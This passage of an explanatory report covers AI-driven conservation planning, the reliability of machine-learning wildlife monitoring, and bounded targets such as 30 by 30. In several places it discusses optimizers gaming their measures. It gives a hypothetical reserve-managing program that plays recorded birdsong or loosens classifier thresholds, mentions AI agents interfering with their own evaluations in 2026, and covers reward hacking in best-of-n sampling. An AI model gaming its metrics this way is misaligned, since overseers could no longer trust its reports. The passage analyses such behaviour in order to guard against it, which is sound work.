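Here xᵢ is 1 if the plan includes cell i and 0 if it doesn't, cᵢ is the cell's cost, aᵢⱼ is the amount of species j's range inside the cell, and tⱼ is the target. Sarkar defined biodiversity as whatever this kind of procedure optimizes.

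Marxan can't check every combination of thousands of cells, so it uses simulated annealing. It starts with one set of cells and repeatedly tries small random changes. It accepts many changes that make the plan worse early in the search, but almost none later. Accepting them early helps it escape from mediocre plans that no single change would improve.

Marxan gives a plan no credit for protecting a species beyond its target. If the target for a frog is 10% of its range, Marxan will choose a plan that protects 10% over one that protects 40% and costs slightly more. Marxan cannot check whether 10% is enough for the frog, so the plan's value for the frog depends on the target being right.

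### Learning in a simulated ecosystem

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2022), in *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence*, introduced CAPTAIN, a program that learns by trial and error. The New Zealand programs are later versions of it. In place of a fixed map, CAPTAIN has a simulated ecosystem that changes while it plans:

1. The simulator fills a grid with individuals of many species, which die, reproduce and spread.
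2. Human disturbance increases and the climate warms, and both kill sensitive species faster than hardy ones.
3. CAPTAIN surveys the grid. For each block of 25 cells, a small neural network takes in facts such as the block's cost and how many of its species have no protection elsewhere.
4. CAPTAIN protects one block per step until the budget runs out. Protection keeps disturbance in the block low but doesn't stop climate change.
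5. At the end, CAPTAIN receives a reward that depends on which species have survived.

CAPTAIN trains its network by changing the parameters at random, running a whole simulation with each version, and shifting the parameters toward the versions that received higher rewards. If every species has the same value, CAPTAIN learns to minimize extinctions. Researchers can also value each species by its market price, or ignore species and reward the number of protected cells.

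### Species, money or area

In the 2022 experiments, Silvestro and colleagues compared these three objectives with random protection across 250 simulations. When CAPTAIN minimized species loss, it protected an average of 26% more species than random protection and did better than random in 97.2% of the simulations. When it maximized commercial value, such as the price of timber, it reduced species losses by only 10.9%, because it gave up many low-value species to save a few high-value ones.

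When the algorithm maximized protected area, it bought the cheapest cells and protected 27.6% more of them than random protection did, but 13.6% more species died out. Under both of these objectives, the results varied so much that species losses did not differ significantly from those under random protection. The experiment therefore shows that a government could report over a quarter more protected land with no clear benefit to species, but not that maximizing area is worse than choosing at random.

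This is probably because the simulator makes protection cheaper where people disturb the land less, so the cheapest cells are the ones that need protection least. Governments often similarly put reserves where nobody wants to farm, log or fish.

Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2025), in *The 30 by 30 biodiversity commitment and financial disclosure*, point out that the easiest way to meet the UN commitment to protect 30% of land and sea is to protect the cheapest areas. In further simulations, they compared plans made with different metrics. They warn that plans based on the simple metrics common in corporate disclosure can benefit nature significantly less than plans based on more comprehensive ones.

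The species objective worked well partly because CAPTAIN learned to choose blocks that complemented one another. In one simulation, it protected ten of 100 blocks. Together they held more species than any of 10,000 random sets of ten, although CAPTAIN did not simply choose the blocks with the most species. The ten blocks contained 447 species, but only 421 survived in the whole simulation because reserves don't protect species from heat. An index that counted species inside reserves would not have recorded these losses.

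Up-to-date data also mattered more than perfect data. CAPTAIN's advantage over random choice was 26% with a full count at every step and 24.9% with error-prone species lists of the kind volunteers make. It was 20% with one perfect survey at the start.

### The trees of Madagascar

CAPTAIN beat Marxan in 64% of the simulations when both programs spent the whole budget at once, and in 77.2% when they protected one block at a time. But the researchers had trained CAPTAIN in the same kind of simulation used to score the two programs, which gave it an advantage.

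The researchers also tested CAPTAIN and Marxan on data for 1,517 tree species found only in Madagascar, with the island divided into 22,394 squares. The budget covered at most a tenth of the squares, and the target was to protect 10% of each species' potential range. Each species' tolerance of disturbance was unknown, so the researchers drew tolerance values at random and repeated the test 50 times. CAPTAIN met the target for every species in 68% of the repeats, while Marxan did so in at most 2%. The typical species had 22% of its range inside CAPTAIN's reserves and 14% inside Marxan's.

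This is good evidence that CAPTAIN handles a tight budget better than Marxan. But Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet all the targets, with no limit on the total cost, and the researchers had to add penalties to keep it within a fixed budget. The ranges also came from habitat models, so the test measures which program covers more of a predicted range, not which one saves more trees.

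### A small weight on biodiversity

A planner with several objectives has to combine them in one reward. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Ecological Restoration for Climate and Biodiversity*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues (2026) trained CAPTAIN to choose land for restoration, varying the weights on carbon and species' extinction risk while keeping the weight on cost fixed.

One study tested five sets of weights in 100 simulated landscapes with 500 species each. With no weight on biodiversity, the number of threatened species fell by about 25%. With four times as much weight on carbon as on biodiversity, it fell by more than 60%, nearly as much as when carbon had no weight. The loss of carbon was small, and sales of carbon credits would still have covered about 90% of the cost of restoration.

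They then applied three of these objectives to about 3,800 species of trees and shrubs in South America's Atlantic Forest, with the same area to restore each time. The ranges come from 30 runs with different guesses for missing data:

| Objective | Carbon gained (tons per hectare) | Species left entirely outside restored land | Species still endangered or critically endangered |
|---|---|---|---|
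| Carbon only | 69–70 | 42–55 | 15–38 |
| Equal weights | 54–59 | 3–16 | 0–4 |
| Biodiversity only | 30–37 | 2–8 | 0–1 |

About 420 species started in the two highest-risk categories. Leaving biodiversity out of the objective did far more harm than giving it too little weight, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of omitted attributes would suggest. But in their theorem every omitted attribute falls to its lowest possible level, whereas here most of the endangered species improved even under the carbon objective. CAPTAIN's only action was to remove disturbance from land, which helps most native plants whatever the objective. A program that could also plant fast-growing foreign trees might have left the native species much worse off.

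The last column also looks better than it should because the software lowers species' risk categories by rule. If the restored cells a species occupies equal a quarter to half of its natural range, and its range isn't shrinking, its risk falls by two categories. The software would immediately reclassify a critically endangered tree that meets these conditions as vulnerable, without a field survey. The column therefore partly measures how much restored land overlaps with each species' range.

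### Paving for ecosystem services

The clearest failure comes from an objective based on money. Yao (2026), in *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin*, trained a program to change land use on the shore of Lake Malawi so as to maximize the value of ecosystem services. The values per hectare came from Costanza's global estimates, scaled to a study of a Malawian wetland:

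| Land use | Value per hectare per year |
|---|---|
| Built area | $295 |
| Crops | $246 |
| Trees | $238 |
| Rangeland | $184 |
| Bare ground | $0 |

With nothing else in the reward, the program spread buildings across the landscape. By Yao's figures, replacing a hectare of trees with buildings adds $57 a year, and replacing a hectare of rangeland adds $111. Yao had put the lake and the wetlands off limits, but the program would have had little reason to build there anyway, since by the same figures wetland is worth $1,136 a hectare and open water $554.

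Yao then added bonuses for keeping each type of land in compact blocks and for trees beside water, and a penalty for farms and buildings there. Development became more compact and trees returned to the shore. Yao also raised the value of crops by 35%, to represent farming that restores the soil, and the program switched to expanding cropland. Changing this one coefficient, which someone with an interest in farming could easily argue for, changed what the program did with most of the land.

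This program was not a strong optimizer. A simple search that always took the best next step beat it on all 24 test areas, and the program achieved only about two-thirds of the simple search's gain. The program still produced urban sprawl because the price list made buildings worth more than forest.

### Scoring the New Zealand plans

Quintero Ossa and colleagues report how many of the 583 New Zealand marine species end up in each Red List category under five versions of CAPTAIN. The two right-hand columns below give the Red List Index (RLI) for these counts, first with equal steps between categories and then with weights that follow extinction risk.

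| Program | Least concern | Near threatened | Vulnerable | Endangered | Critically endangered | RLI, equal steps | RLI, weights by risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 395 | 86 | 30 | 12 | 60 | 0.8552 | 0.9472 |
| A: original method, 1,000 cells at a time | 532 | 24 | 18 | 4 | 5 | 0.9684 | 0.9952 |
| B: original method, 50 cells at a time | 545 | 27 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 0.9798 | 0.9956 |
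| C: newer learning algorithm | 530 | 38 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0.9726 | 0.9947 |
| D: as C, but predicts a range of outcomes | 540 | 28 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.9767 | 0.9956 |
| E: as D, trained on the worst quarter of simulations | 548 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0.9787 | 0.9955 |

Program E leaves the most species of least concern, 548 against 545 for B. But it also leaves two species endangered and two more vulnerable, so B scores higher on both versions of the index. E ranks above B only if seven near-threatened species count for more than two vulnerable and two endangered ones together, as they do if a planner simply counts the species that are not of least concern.

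Whether A or C scores better depends on which of the two official weightings is used. C leaves 15 species threatened and A leaves 27, so C scores better with equal steps. With weights by risk, A scores better because C leaves one more species critically endangered, which counts for more than the four extra endangered and nine extra vulnerable species under A.

These margins are not a sound basis for choosing a program, because they come from single training runs and simulated outcomes. Each program got the same counts in tests against ten random patterns of disturbance, because the disturbances were too mild to move any species into another category. Program E was meant to learn to cope with bad luck, but the simulation gave it little opportunity to do so.

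The programs were also maximizing a reward other than the RLI. For C, D and E, the researchers designed one that compares each newly protected cell with the average of the cells still available, because the original reward gave the newer algorithm almost nothing to learn from. Technical choices like this add another proxy between what people value and the plan.

### Who writes the objective

In these experiments, the researchers chose the reward, what the program could observe and which actions it could take. Chapman, Scoville and colleagues (2022), in *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy*, argue that these choices are a form of political power, even if elected officials still make the final decision. If a program for managing a fishery observes only the number of fish and can only set an annual quota, it cannot propose closing a spawning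 ground for a season, and ministers who rely on it may never consider that option.

Chapman and colleagues worry most about private companies, which could gain influence over policy by owning the software used to frame it. It could also become unclear who is responsible for bad outcomes. If a fish stock collapsed after officials followed a program's advice, the program's developer might argue in court that nobody could have foreseen what it would learn. Chapman and colleagues want developers to consult the people affected and publish their code and training methods, and they want legal experts to settle who is liable. CAPTAIN's code is public, though two of its main developers are also affiliated with a company, Captain Technologies.

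In *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Silvestro, Goria and colleagues respond to the related criticism that global priority maps ignore local people. They propose adding a second term to CAPTAIN's reward, based on what local groups think of its plans. People could choose between pairs of maps, mark hunting grounds and sacred sites, or answer surveys. CAPTAIN would then produce a new plan, and the process would repeat until people were satisfied.

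Groups often disagree, and an average can hide this. Suppose three groups rate three plans from 0 to 10:

| Plan | Fishers | Herders | Hunters | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 7.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6.7 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 | 5 |

Maximizing the average selects Plan 1, which probably costs the hunters their livelihood. Silvestro and colleagues instead propose a max-min rule, which selects the plan whose least satisfied group is best off:

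π* = argmax over π of minᵢ Rᵢ(π)

Here π is a plan and Rᵢ(π) is group i's satisfaction with it. The rule selects Plan 3. It protects minorities, which matters because governments have often expelled people from their land to create parks. But many people would prefer Plan 2, which lowers the hunters' satisfaction by one point and raises that of the other groups by two and three. The rule also gives every group a reason to exaggerate its unhappiness, and it does nothing for people whom the organizers fail to list as a group.

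Nobody has tried the proposal in the field. Its designers want to test the software first on language models playing villagers and officials. They insist that these tests can never replace asking real people, partly because the models' training text contains so little Indigenous knowledge.

### Beyond the permitted actions

Limiting an optimizer's actions can hide a flaw in its objective. In the restoration study, the reward for a species depends on the share of its population that lives on restored land. Suppose a critically endangered tree has 1,000 individuals, 300 of them on restored land. Felling 600 of the other 700 would raise the share from 30% to 75% and make the reward for that species two and a half times as large. CAPTAIN can't do this because it can only remove disturbance, but a program with the same biodiversity objective and the power to issue logging permits could.

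Safeguards can also fail unnoticed while the optimizer is weak. Yao's program was supposed to stop if the land began returning much less water to the air, but the permitted decrease was 100%, so the limit could never take effect. The failure did little damage in a simulation of one stretch of shore.

Simulators also have gaps. Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, trained a program to set fishing quotas for a simple model fishery where mathematicians already know the best policy. The program's total reward was indistinguishable from the best possible, but its quotas for very large fish stocks were clearly too low because such stocks had rarely appeared in training. This mistake was harmless, since it only left more fish uncaught. A stronger optimizer would be more likely to push an ecosystem into conditions that its simulator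 had never covered, and its mistakes there might be harmful.

The sprawl at Lake Malawi was obvious on a map, so Yao could correct the reward. A stronger optimizer with the corrected reward might find a plan with a less visible fault. Human feedback would catch some of these faults, but it would also give the optimizer something new to influence. CAPTAIN can raise a group's satisfaction only by drawing a better map, while a program that could talk to the villagers might get a higher rating by making promises it couldn't keep.

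## Machine-learning monitoring and the integrity of the measurements

CAPTAIN did almost as well with error-prone species lists as with perfect counts, but in its simulations nobody had a reason to falsify a list. Real indices depend on records from cameras, microphones, satellites and volunteers, and machine-learning programs now identify many of the species in those records. These programs make mistakes, and they also give anyone who wants a better score new ways to alter the records without any change in the ecosystem.

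### From an aardvark to an index

Suppose an aardvark walks past a camera trap, which takes a picture whenever something moves in front of it. The picture might reach a published index like this:

1. A detector finds the animal in the picture and draws a box around it.
2. A classifier names the species in the box and gives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
3. The record goes into a database with its time and place.
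4. A distribution model combines it with other records and with maps of climate and vegetation to estimate where the species lives, including places that nobody has surveyed.
5. An index summarizes these estimates for many species.

A mistake in step 2 affects everything after it. If the classifier labels the aardvark a giant pangolin, the model may add the surrounding woodland to the pangolin's range, and a planner may then get credit for protecting pangolins there.

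Sound recordings go through similar steps. BirdNET, a widely used classifier, recognizes more than 6,000 bird species. A newer one, Perch v2, covers more than 15,000 species of birds, mammals, amphibians and insects, according to *DeepForestSound* (2026). Ecologists can also filter environmental DNA, the genetic traces that organisms shed, from river water and match it to a library of DNA from known species, though the current may have carried the traces a long way. Satellites cover the Earth more evenly than any of these methods. But Jetz, Balfour and colleagues point out in *Global biodiversity measurement to meet scale-dependent needs and opportunities* that satellites can measure only some aspects of biodiversity, and that interpreting their images requires data from the ground.

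### Accuracy at new sites

The best recent classifiers are very good. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) compared four classifiers on 31,131 camera-trap pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA and the two YOLO models were trained on African pictures, and SpeciesNet was trained on more than 65 million pictures covering over 2,000 labels. None of the test pictures came from datasets used to train DeepFaune-SSA.

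| Model | Species named correctly | Animal found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1% | 98.4% |
| YOLOv10x | 55.6% | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x | 54.7% | 75.5% |
| SpeciesNet | 53.0% | 97.7% |

The YOLO models missed the animal in about a quarter of the pictures. SpeciesNet nearly always found it but named a species only 57% of the time, and in most other cases gave a broader label such as "mammal". Fergus counted broad labels as wrong because they wouldn't alert a ranger looking for rhinos. Broad labels do less harm to an index than wrong species names would. When SpeciesNet did name a species, it was right 93.6% of the time.

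DeepFaune-SSA was about equally accurate in desert, savanna and woodland, but the accuracy of other systems varies more. *DeepForestVisionV2* (2026) reports 89% accuracy for cameras inside African forests and 72% for cameras on riverbanks. In *A strongly annotated passive acoustic dataset for tropical bird monitoring* (2026), 53% to 86% of a bird-sound detector's detections were correct, depending on which part of the data the researchers held back for testing. *SEABAD* (2026) tested whether BirdNET, without retraining, could tell which Southeast Asian recordings contained birds. BirdNET was right 68.6% of the time, while models trained on the SEABAD dataset scored above 99%.

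One reason for these gaps is that classifiers tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals, as *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) puts it. If most of the leopard pictures in training came from one camera, the classifier may partly learn to recognize the tree behind the leopard. Tests can hide this problem if they use data from the same cameras or recordings as the training data. In *A richness-sensitive Acoustic Biodiversity Index from species-level detections*, Saeed, Mikhaylov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on short slices of sound. It scored 70% when slices of the same recording could appear in both training and testing, but 41% when they could not, so the first figure overstates how well it would do on new recordings.

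Accuracy is also lower for rare species, which usually matter most to conservation. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) found that every model it tested did worse once the test included species with fewer than ten pictures. The decline was largest for the model trained on all the pooled data, possibly because it had adapted to the common species. Rarity also makes accuracy hard to check. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) had only three pictures for testing a British classifier on red squirrels at new sites. The results showed that good performance at familiar sites doesn't always carry over to new ones, but three pictures were too few to estimate the classifier's accuracy.

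### Why most alarms for a rare species are false

Even an accurate detector can be wrong most of the time about a rare species. Take a detector with 90% sensitivity, so it raises an alarm for 90% of the recordings that contain the species, and 99% specificity, so it stays silent for 99% of those that don't. For 100,000 recordings, the results depend on how common the species is:

| Species present in | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
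|---|---|---|---|
| 1 recording in 10 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| None | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

If the species in the third row went extinct, the number of alarms would fall from 1,089 to 1,000. An index based on raw alarms would fall by 8%.

A statistician who knows the error rates can correct for this by subtracting the false alarms, but a small error in those rates can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose specificity is 98% at a new site because the insects there sound different. The detector then raises 2,088 alarms, and a correction still based on 99% gives an estimate of 1,222 recordings with the species, when the true number is 100.

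A simpler remedy is to have an ecologist listen to all 1,089 alarms, which would take about an hour if each recording lasts three seconds. This would remove the false alarms but wouldn't recover the ten calls the detector missed.

In Fergus's test, DeepFaune-SSA labeled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 elands as bongos, a rare forest antelope. The test pictures contained no giant pangolins or bongos, so every identification of either species was wrong.

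High confidence scores don't solve the problem. When Saeed and colleagues ran BirdNET on recordings from a zoo in Abu Dhabi, it reported 466 detections of the tawny owl, a woodland bird of cooler climates, with confidence of up to 0.999. The researchers removed these and 51 other detections of species that don't plausibly live wild in Abu Dhabi in July. Some may have been captive birds that BirdNET identified correctly, but they still wouldn't have belonged in an index of wildlife. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (2025) explains that reliable confidence scores are especially hard to get for birdsong, partly because calls overlap and soundscapes vary between habitats.

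False detections are particularly damaging to species counts, because a single one can add a species to the list. Saeed and colleagues simulated a community of 40 species in a region with 100. When they added false detections equal to 30% of the true ones and spread them at random over the region's species, the recorded number of species rose to 100.

### Biased samples

Random errors tend to cancel out as records accumulate, but sampling bias doesn't, so more data from the same places only makes people more confident in the wrong answer. Jetz and colleagues list access, wealth and how easy a species is to detect among the sources of bias in field data. Most records also show only that someone found a species, because few observers write down what they looked for and didn't find.

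A longer search therefore makes a place look richer in species. BirdNET found 25 bird species along a visitor walkway at the Abu Dhabi zoo and 21 in the savanna, but it had analyzed 27 hours of sound from the walkway and only six from the savanna. When Saeed and colleagues compared equal lengths of recording from the same hours of day, the walkway's count fell to about 13. An agency judged on recorded richness could raise its score every year just by buying more microphones.

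Gaps in survey data elsewhere can also inflate a local score. Jetz and colleagues describe a measure of global significance that divides a place's suitability for a species by the total suitability of all the places where the species lives. If a frog lives in ten equally good valleys, each scores one tenth. If surveyors have mapped only two, each of those scores one half. A landowner selling biodiversity credits in a mapped valley would then have a reason to want the other eight left unsurveyed. Companies can create such gaps by withholding their survey data, which many prefer to keep private and few rules oblige them to share.

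### People who tampered with the instruments

Deliberate manipulation differs from both kinds of error because the manipulator can adapt to the checks in place. This is adversarial Goodhart applied to the data, and the best-documented cases involve air pollution.

In February 2016 an air-monitoring station in the Chinese city of Xi'an moved to the roof of a university building. According to a summary of the resulting court case on InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, one defendant used the move to get the station's key and memorize the password to its monitors. From March to June, two of the defendants repeatedly entered the station and stuffed the air samplers with cotton yarn. Another defendant knew about the tampering and asked only that the pollution index come down.

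Zou (2018), in *China to get tough with environmental data manipulation*, reported that a court in Shanxi province later sent five people, including the former head of environmental protection in the city of Linfen, to prison for tampering with air-quality equipment and falsifying data. Other offenders sprayed water near monitoring stations. Li (2018), in *Officials Blasted for Literally Watering Down Bad Air Data*, describes a case in which a water-truck driver lost their job. Spraying can clean the air right beside a station, so the instrument may give an accurate reading that is useless as a guide to the rest of the city.

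The practice has continued despite prison sentences. China's environment minister said in September 2026 that fraud by monitoring agencies was still a serious problem, according to Xinhua's *China steps up crackdown on fraudulent practices in environmental monitoring* (2026). A legal code that took effect the month before explicitly prohibits substituting samples, altering monitoring conditions and fabricating records.

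In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had cheated on laboratory emissions tests with software that detected when a diesel car was being tested. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Regulators tested real cars with working instruments, but the results did not show how much the cars polluted in normal driving.

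### Fake animals

People faked wildlife records long before computers existed. Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code* describes the Charlton brimstone, a butterfly that Linnaeus included in a book of rare insects in 1763. An entomologist later found that someone had painted blue spots on the wings of a common species.

Image generators have made such fakes much easier to produce. In November 2025 a picture of a willow tit, a very rare bird in northeast Scotland, excited birdwatchers until the ornithologist Alexander Lees noticed its deformed feet and beak. *Synthetic Species in Practice* (Anderson, 2026) documents the second AI-generated mantis submitted to iNaturalist, a website where volunteers record wildlife. It was far more plausible than the first, which had impossible anatomy.

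Accidents are probably more common than hoaxes. A photographer in Brazil asked an AI tool to make a picture of an epaulet oriole look better, and the tool turned it into a red-winged blackbird, a North American species that nobody had recorded there. Users have flagged only 1,400 of iNaturalist's more than 610 million images for AI use, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk*. That is about two in a million, not counting any unnoticed fakes.

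At this rate, fakes would hardly affect an index of common birds. Records of rare species are more vulnerable, because a single picture can add a species to a country's list. These cases show that the databases are vulnerable, but none seems to have been an attempt to improve an official score, so they aren't evidence that governments or companies are exploiting them.

### Why an optimizer would change the record

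An optimizer rewarded for an index receives its reward from the recorded number. It can raise that number by improving nature or by changing how the number comes about, and the second is often faster and cheaper. Suppose a program runs a reserve and earns a point for every bird species in its records. Here are some of its options, with invented costs:

| Action | Cost | Delay | Species added to the record | Species added to the reserve |
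|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore a marsh | $1,000,000 | 10 years | 5 | 5 |
| Play recorded birdsong near the microphones | $200 | One day | 40 | 0 |
| Lower the classifier's confidence threshold | $0 | None | 40 | 0 |

The last row is plausible. Saeed and colleagues analyzed six hours of sound from the Zimbabwean savanna and counted 10 species at the strictest threshold they tried and 62 at the loosest. They chose a threshold in between, but a program paid for each species it reports would choose the loosest.

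Some acoustic indices use no classifier and measure only how sound is spread over time and pitch. Two of the six that Saeed and colleagues tested were highest at the zoo's hippopotamus pool, where BirdNET detected only four bird species in almost 27 hours. The constant noise of water pumps probably caused the high scores. A program maximizing either index could therefore raise its score by adding pump noise to a forest.

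The program can find these plans without any concept of cheating. Even if it can only choose where to put microphones, it will tend to pick places where background noise causes false detections, because those places score well. In 2026, some AI agents interfered with their own evaluations by changing the settings.

### Defenses

Random audits work well against widespread tampering. If a manager has tampered with 20 of 200 monitoring sites and independent surveyors revisit ten chosen at random, they have about a 66% chance of visiting at least one of the 20. If the manager has faked only one site, the chance drops to 5%, and one faked site may be enough to distort the score for a rare species. Audits should therefore also cover every record that has a large effect on the score, such as the first sighting of a threatened species. The manager must not know in advance which sites the auditors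 will visit, because they might keep only those sites in good condition.

Testing a classifier at sites held back from training shows whether it works in new places, as in Fergus's comparison, but doesn't protect against someone who deliberately feeds it misleading sounds or pictures.

Measurements are harder to fake when they are checked with a different kind of instrument. Researchers exposed the gap between Volkswagen's laboratory and road emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. Similarly, playing birdsong through a loudspeaker can cause a false detection at a microphone, but it won't put a bird in front of a camera or leave the bird's DNA in a pond. Someone could still pour water from an aviary into the pond, but faking several kinds of evidence consistently takes more work.

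Archives of raw data let other people repeat the analysis with a better classifier or a stricter filter. eBird, another database of volunteers' sightings, asks contributors to keep the original technical data in their photographs. It hides AI-generated images from the public and treats a rare-bird record supported by one as falsified. But its curators might well have missed one of the examples it gives, a picture of a grasshopper sparrow to which AI had added a false stripe and a new lower bill. Archiving raw audio also can't reveal that a sound came from a loudspeaker, since the recording is an accurate copy of what reached the microphone.

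Fully open archives also carry risks. Fergus warns that poachers could use time-stamped pictures of rhinos as a live map, and camera traps regularly photograph people who never agreed to it. Giving auditors access under strict conditions is probably better than publishing everything.

The most important defense is to separate those who act from those who measure, but this often fails in practice. China's environment ministry ran more than 1,300 air-quality stations itself by 2018, and Li reports that it still had to admit punishments for interference were too weak. For an AI system managing a reserve, separation would mean that the system couldn't edit the database, set the classifier's threshold, choose the monitoring sites or hire the auditors. It would still control the land around the sensors, so people would have to inspect that land too.

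Timing can help to expose manipulation. *Biodiversity indicators miss local and short-term change*, by Hébert, Jousse and colleagues, reports how well 78 scientists and practitioners thought six common indicators would track change, assuming unlimited and unbiased data. They had little confidence that the indicators could detect changes over less than six years. Wildlife often responds slowly to conservation, and random variation can hide a real trend for years. If a wildlife index jumps a year after a manager starts earning money from it, the agency should send surveyors before paying.

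## Bounded targets in the Kunming-Montreal framework and the nature-positive goal

A bounded target has a stated level and no reward for exceeding it. A reserve manager who is paid for every species in the records always has a reason to fake one more, but if the payments stop at an agreed number, that reason disappears once the manager reaches that number. Most of the numerical goals that governments have set for nature are bounded, including the pledge to conserve 30% of the world's land and sea by 2030.

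### Four kinds of goal

Suppose a lake has 600 ducks, and an agency gives a program one of these goals:

| Kind of goal | Instruction | Effect on the score of going from 1,000 ducks to 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | As many ducks as possible | Rises |
| Threshold | At least 1,000 ducks by 2030 | None |
| Range | Between 800 and 1,200 ducks | Falls |
| Path | 100 more ducks each year until there are 1,000 | None |

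Only the range penalizes excess. A threshold gives a program no reason either to produce 3,000 ducks or to avoid producing them. It also doesn't restrict what happens before the deadline, so the program could let the flock shrink to 50 and then release 950 farmed ducks in December 2029. A path rules out the collapse but still allows the program to use farmed ducks.

The Kunming-Montreal framework mixes levels with directions. Here are its main commitments, mostly in the wording that Dwyer (2026), in *COP17*, quotes or summarizes, together with the nature-positive goal:

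| Commitment | What it requires | Kind of goal |
|---|---|---|
| Target 2 | At least 30% of degraded areas under effective restoration by 2030 | Threshold |
| Target 3 | At least 30% of land and sea conserved by 2030 | Threshold |
| Target 4 | An end to human-caused extinction of known threatened species | Threshold of zero |
| Target 4, another part | Significantly lower extinction risk | Direction with no level |
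| Target 6 | Half the rate of introduction of invasive species | Threshold for a rate |
| Goal A for 2050 | A tenth of the extinction rate and risk | Threshold |
| Goal A, another part | Substantially more natural ecosystem area | Direction with no level |
| Nature positive | Recovery from a 2020 baseline under way by 2030 and complete by 2050 | Path |

Halving the rate at which invasive species arrive, as Target 6 requires, is a weaker bound than it looks because the damage depends largely on the accumulated total. If 40 invasive species a year were reaching a country, it could meet the target with 20 a year and still have 400 more after 20 years.

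Many companies and conservation groups use the nature-positive goal as a slogan. A country that cleared its forests in the 1990s needs to do little to improve on the goal's 2020 baseline, because it starts from a low level. Full recovery by 2050 would correct this, but recovery has to be measured against a reference state, and people disagree about reference states for the same reasons they disagree about the baselines of intactness indices. If people measure only the net total, a gain in one place can also hide a loss in another.

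### The argument for bounds

The case for bounded targets can be put like this:

1. Every index of nature differs in some way from what people value.
2. Beyond some point, the harder an optimizer pushes an index, the more damage this difference does.
3. Nobody knows in advance where that point is.
4. An optimizer that has met a bounded target gains nothing by pushing the index further.
5. So a bounded target that ordinary methods can reach is safer than an instruction to maximize.

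Recent work on language models supports the second premise. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and a second program picks the one it scores highest. As n grows, the true quality of the chosen answer often rises and then falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this pattern as inevitable in a broad class of such methods. It doesn't occur with every score, however, because wider search keeps helping when the errors follow a bell curve. The paper's remedy is hedging, which limits how strongly the score drives the choice. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead applies pessimism, which marks down options whose value is uncertain. Unlike a bounded target, which changes the objective, both remedies keep the score as the objective and weaken the search.

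Maier and colleagues defend the third premise for general-purpose AI. It also creates a difficulty for the conclusion, because we can't be sure that a given target lies below the point where damage starts if nobody knows where that point is. Choosing a level that people have already reached somewhere by ordinary means helps, because they can examine the result.

### The cheapest 30%

An optimizer can meet a target as written, at the lowest cost, without serving its purpose. Suppose a country has 60,000 square kilometers of desert, 30,000 of forest and 10,000 of wetland, and protection costs $1,000, $5,000 and $20,000 per square kilometer, respectively. The cheapest way to protect 30% of the country is to protect half the desert, for $30 million. Protecting 30% of each ecosystem costs $123 million. In the CAPTAIN simulations, a program rewarded for protected area similarly bought the cheapest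 cells, with no clear benefit to species.

A bound makes this problem worse in one respect. A program with a 30% target stops once it has protected enough desert to meet the target, whereas a program that maximized protected area would eventually protect the wetlands too, if it had enough money.

The full wording of Target 3 is a much better goal than its 30% figure alone. Protected Planet (2024), the official evaluation of the target, stresses that it also requires effective management, fair governance and respect for the rights of Indigenous peoples and local communities. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Summary, conclusions and key messages of the global review of collective progress* (2026) finds that national targets match these qualitative parts less well than they match the number. Protected Planet estimated that only 8.52% of the world's land was both protected and connected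 to other protected land, about half of the protected total. PIPAP, a portal on protected areas in the Pacific islands, describes research showing that biodiversity is still declining inside many protected sites.

This objection is about the choice of measure. Separate thresholds for each ecosystem, for connectivity and for the state of wildlife inside reserves would remove the easiest loopholes to exploit, but they would also make the target much harder to check.

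### Certainty has no ceiling

An agent with a bounded target can still keep raising the probability that it has met the target. Suppose an outcome scores 1 if there are at least 1,000 ducks and 0 otherwise. The average score is then the probability of success, so an agent that maximizes it always has something left to do. Posting a guard might raise the probability from 95% to 99%, stocking a second lake might raise it to 99.9%, and taking over every farm upstream to 99.99%.

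*Optimizing Quantiles in Preference-based Markov Decision Processes* (Gilbert, Weng and Xu, 2016) studies goals of this type, where the agent must ensure a certain level of satisfaction with high probability. The method solves a series of maximization problems, each with a target built into its score. It suits the paper's test case, controlling a data center, because the agent there has few ways to seek extra certainty. A stronger agent with more options could do great harm to gain the last hundredth of a percent of certainty.

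The obvious repair is to bound the probability too, for instance by accepting any plan with at least a 95% chance of success. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, worked out a general method for agents of this kind. The user chooses several quantities and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an aspiration. The agent then proceeds as follows:

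1. It works backward through a model of the world to estimate which expected totals it can reach from each situation.
2. It selects a few candidate actions, using any procedure the user likes, including a random one.
3. It mixes these actions with probabilities that keep the expected totals inside the acceptable set.
4. After seeing what happened, it works out a new aspiration for the next step and repeats the process.

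The agent never adds the quantities into a single score to maximize. Many actions usually satisfy the aspiration, so the designers can favor cautious ones.

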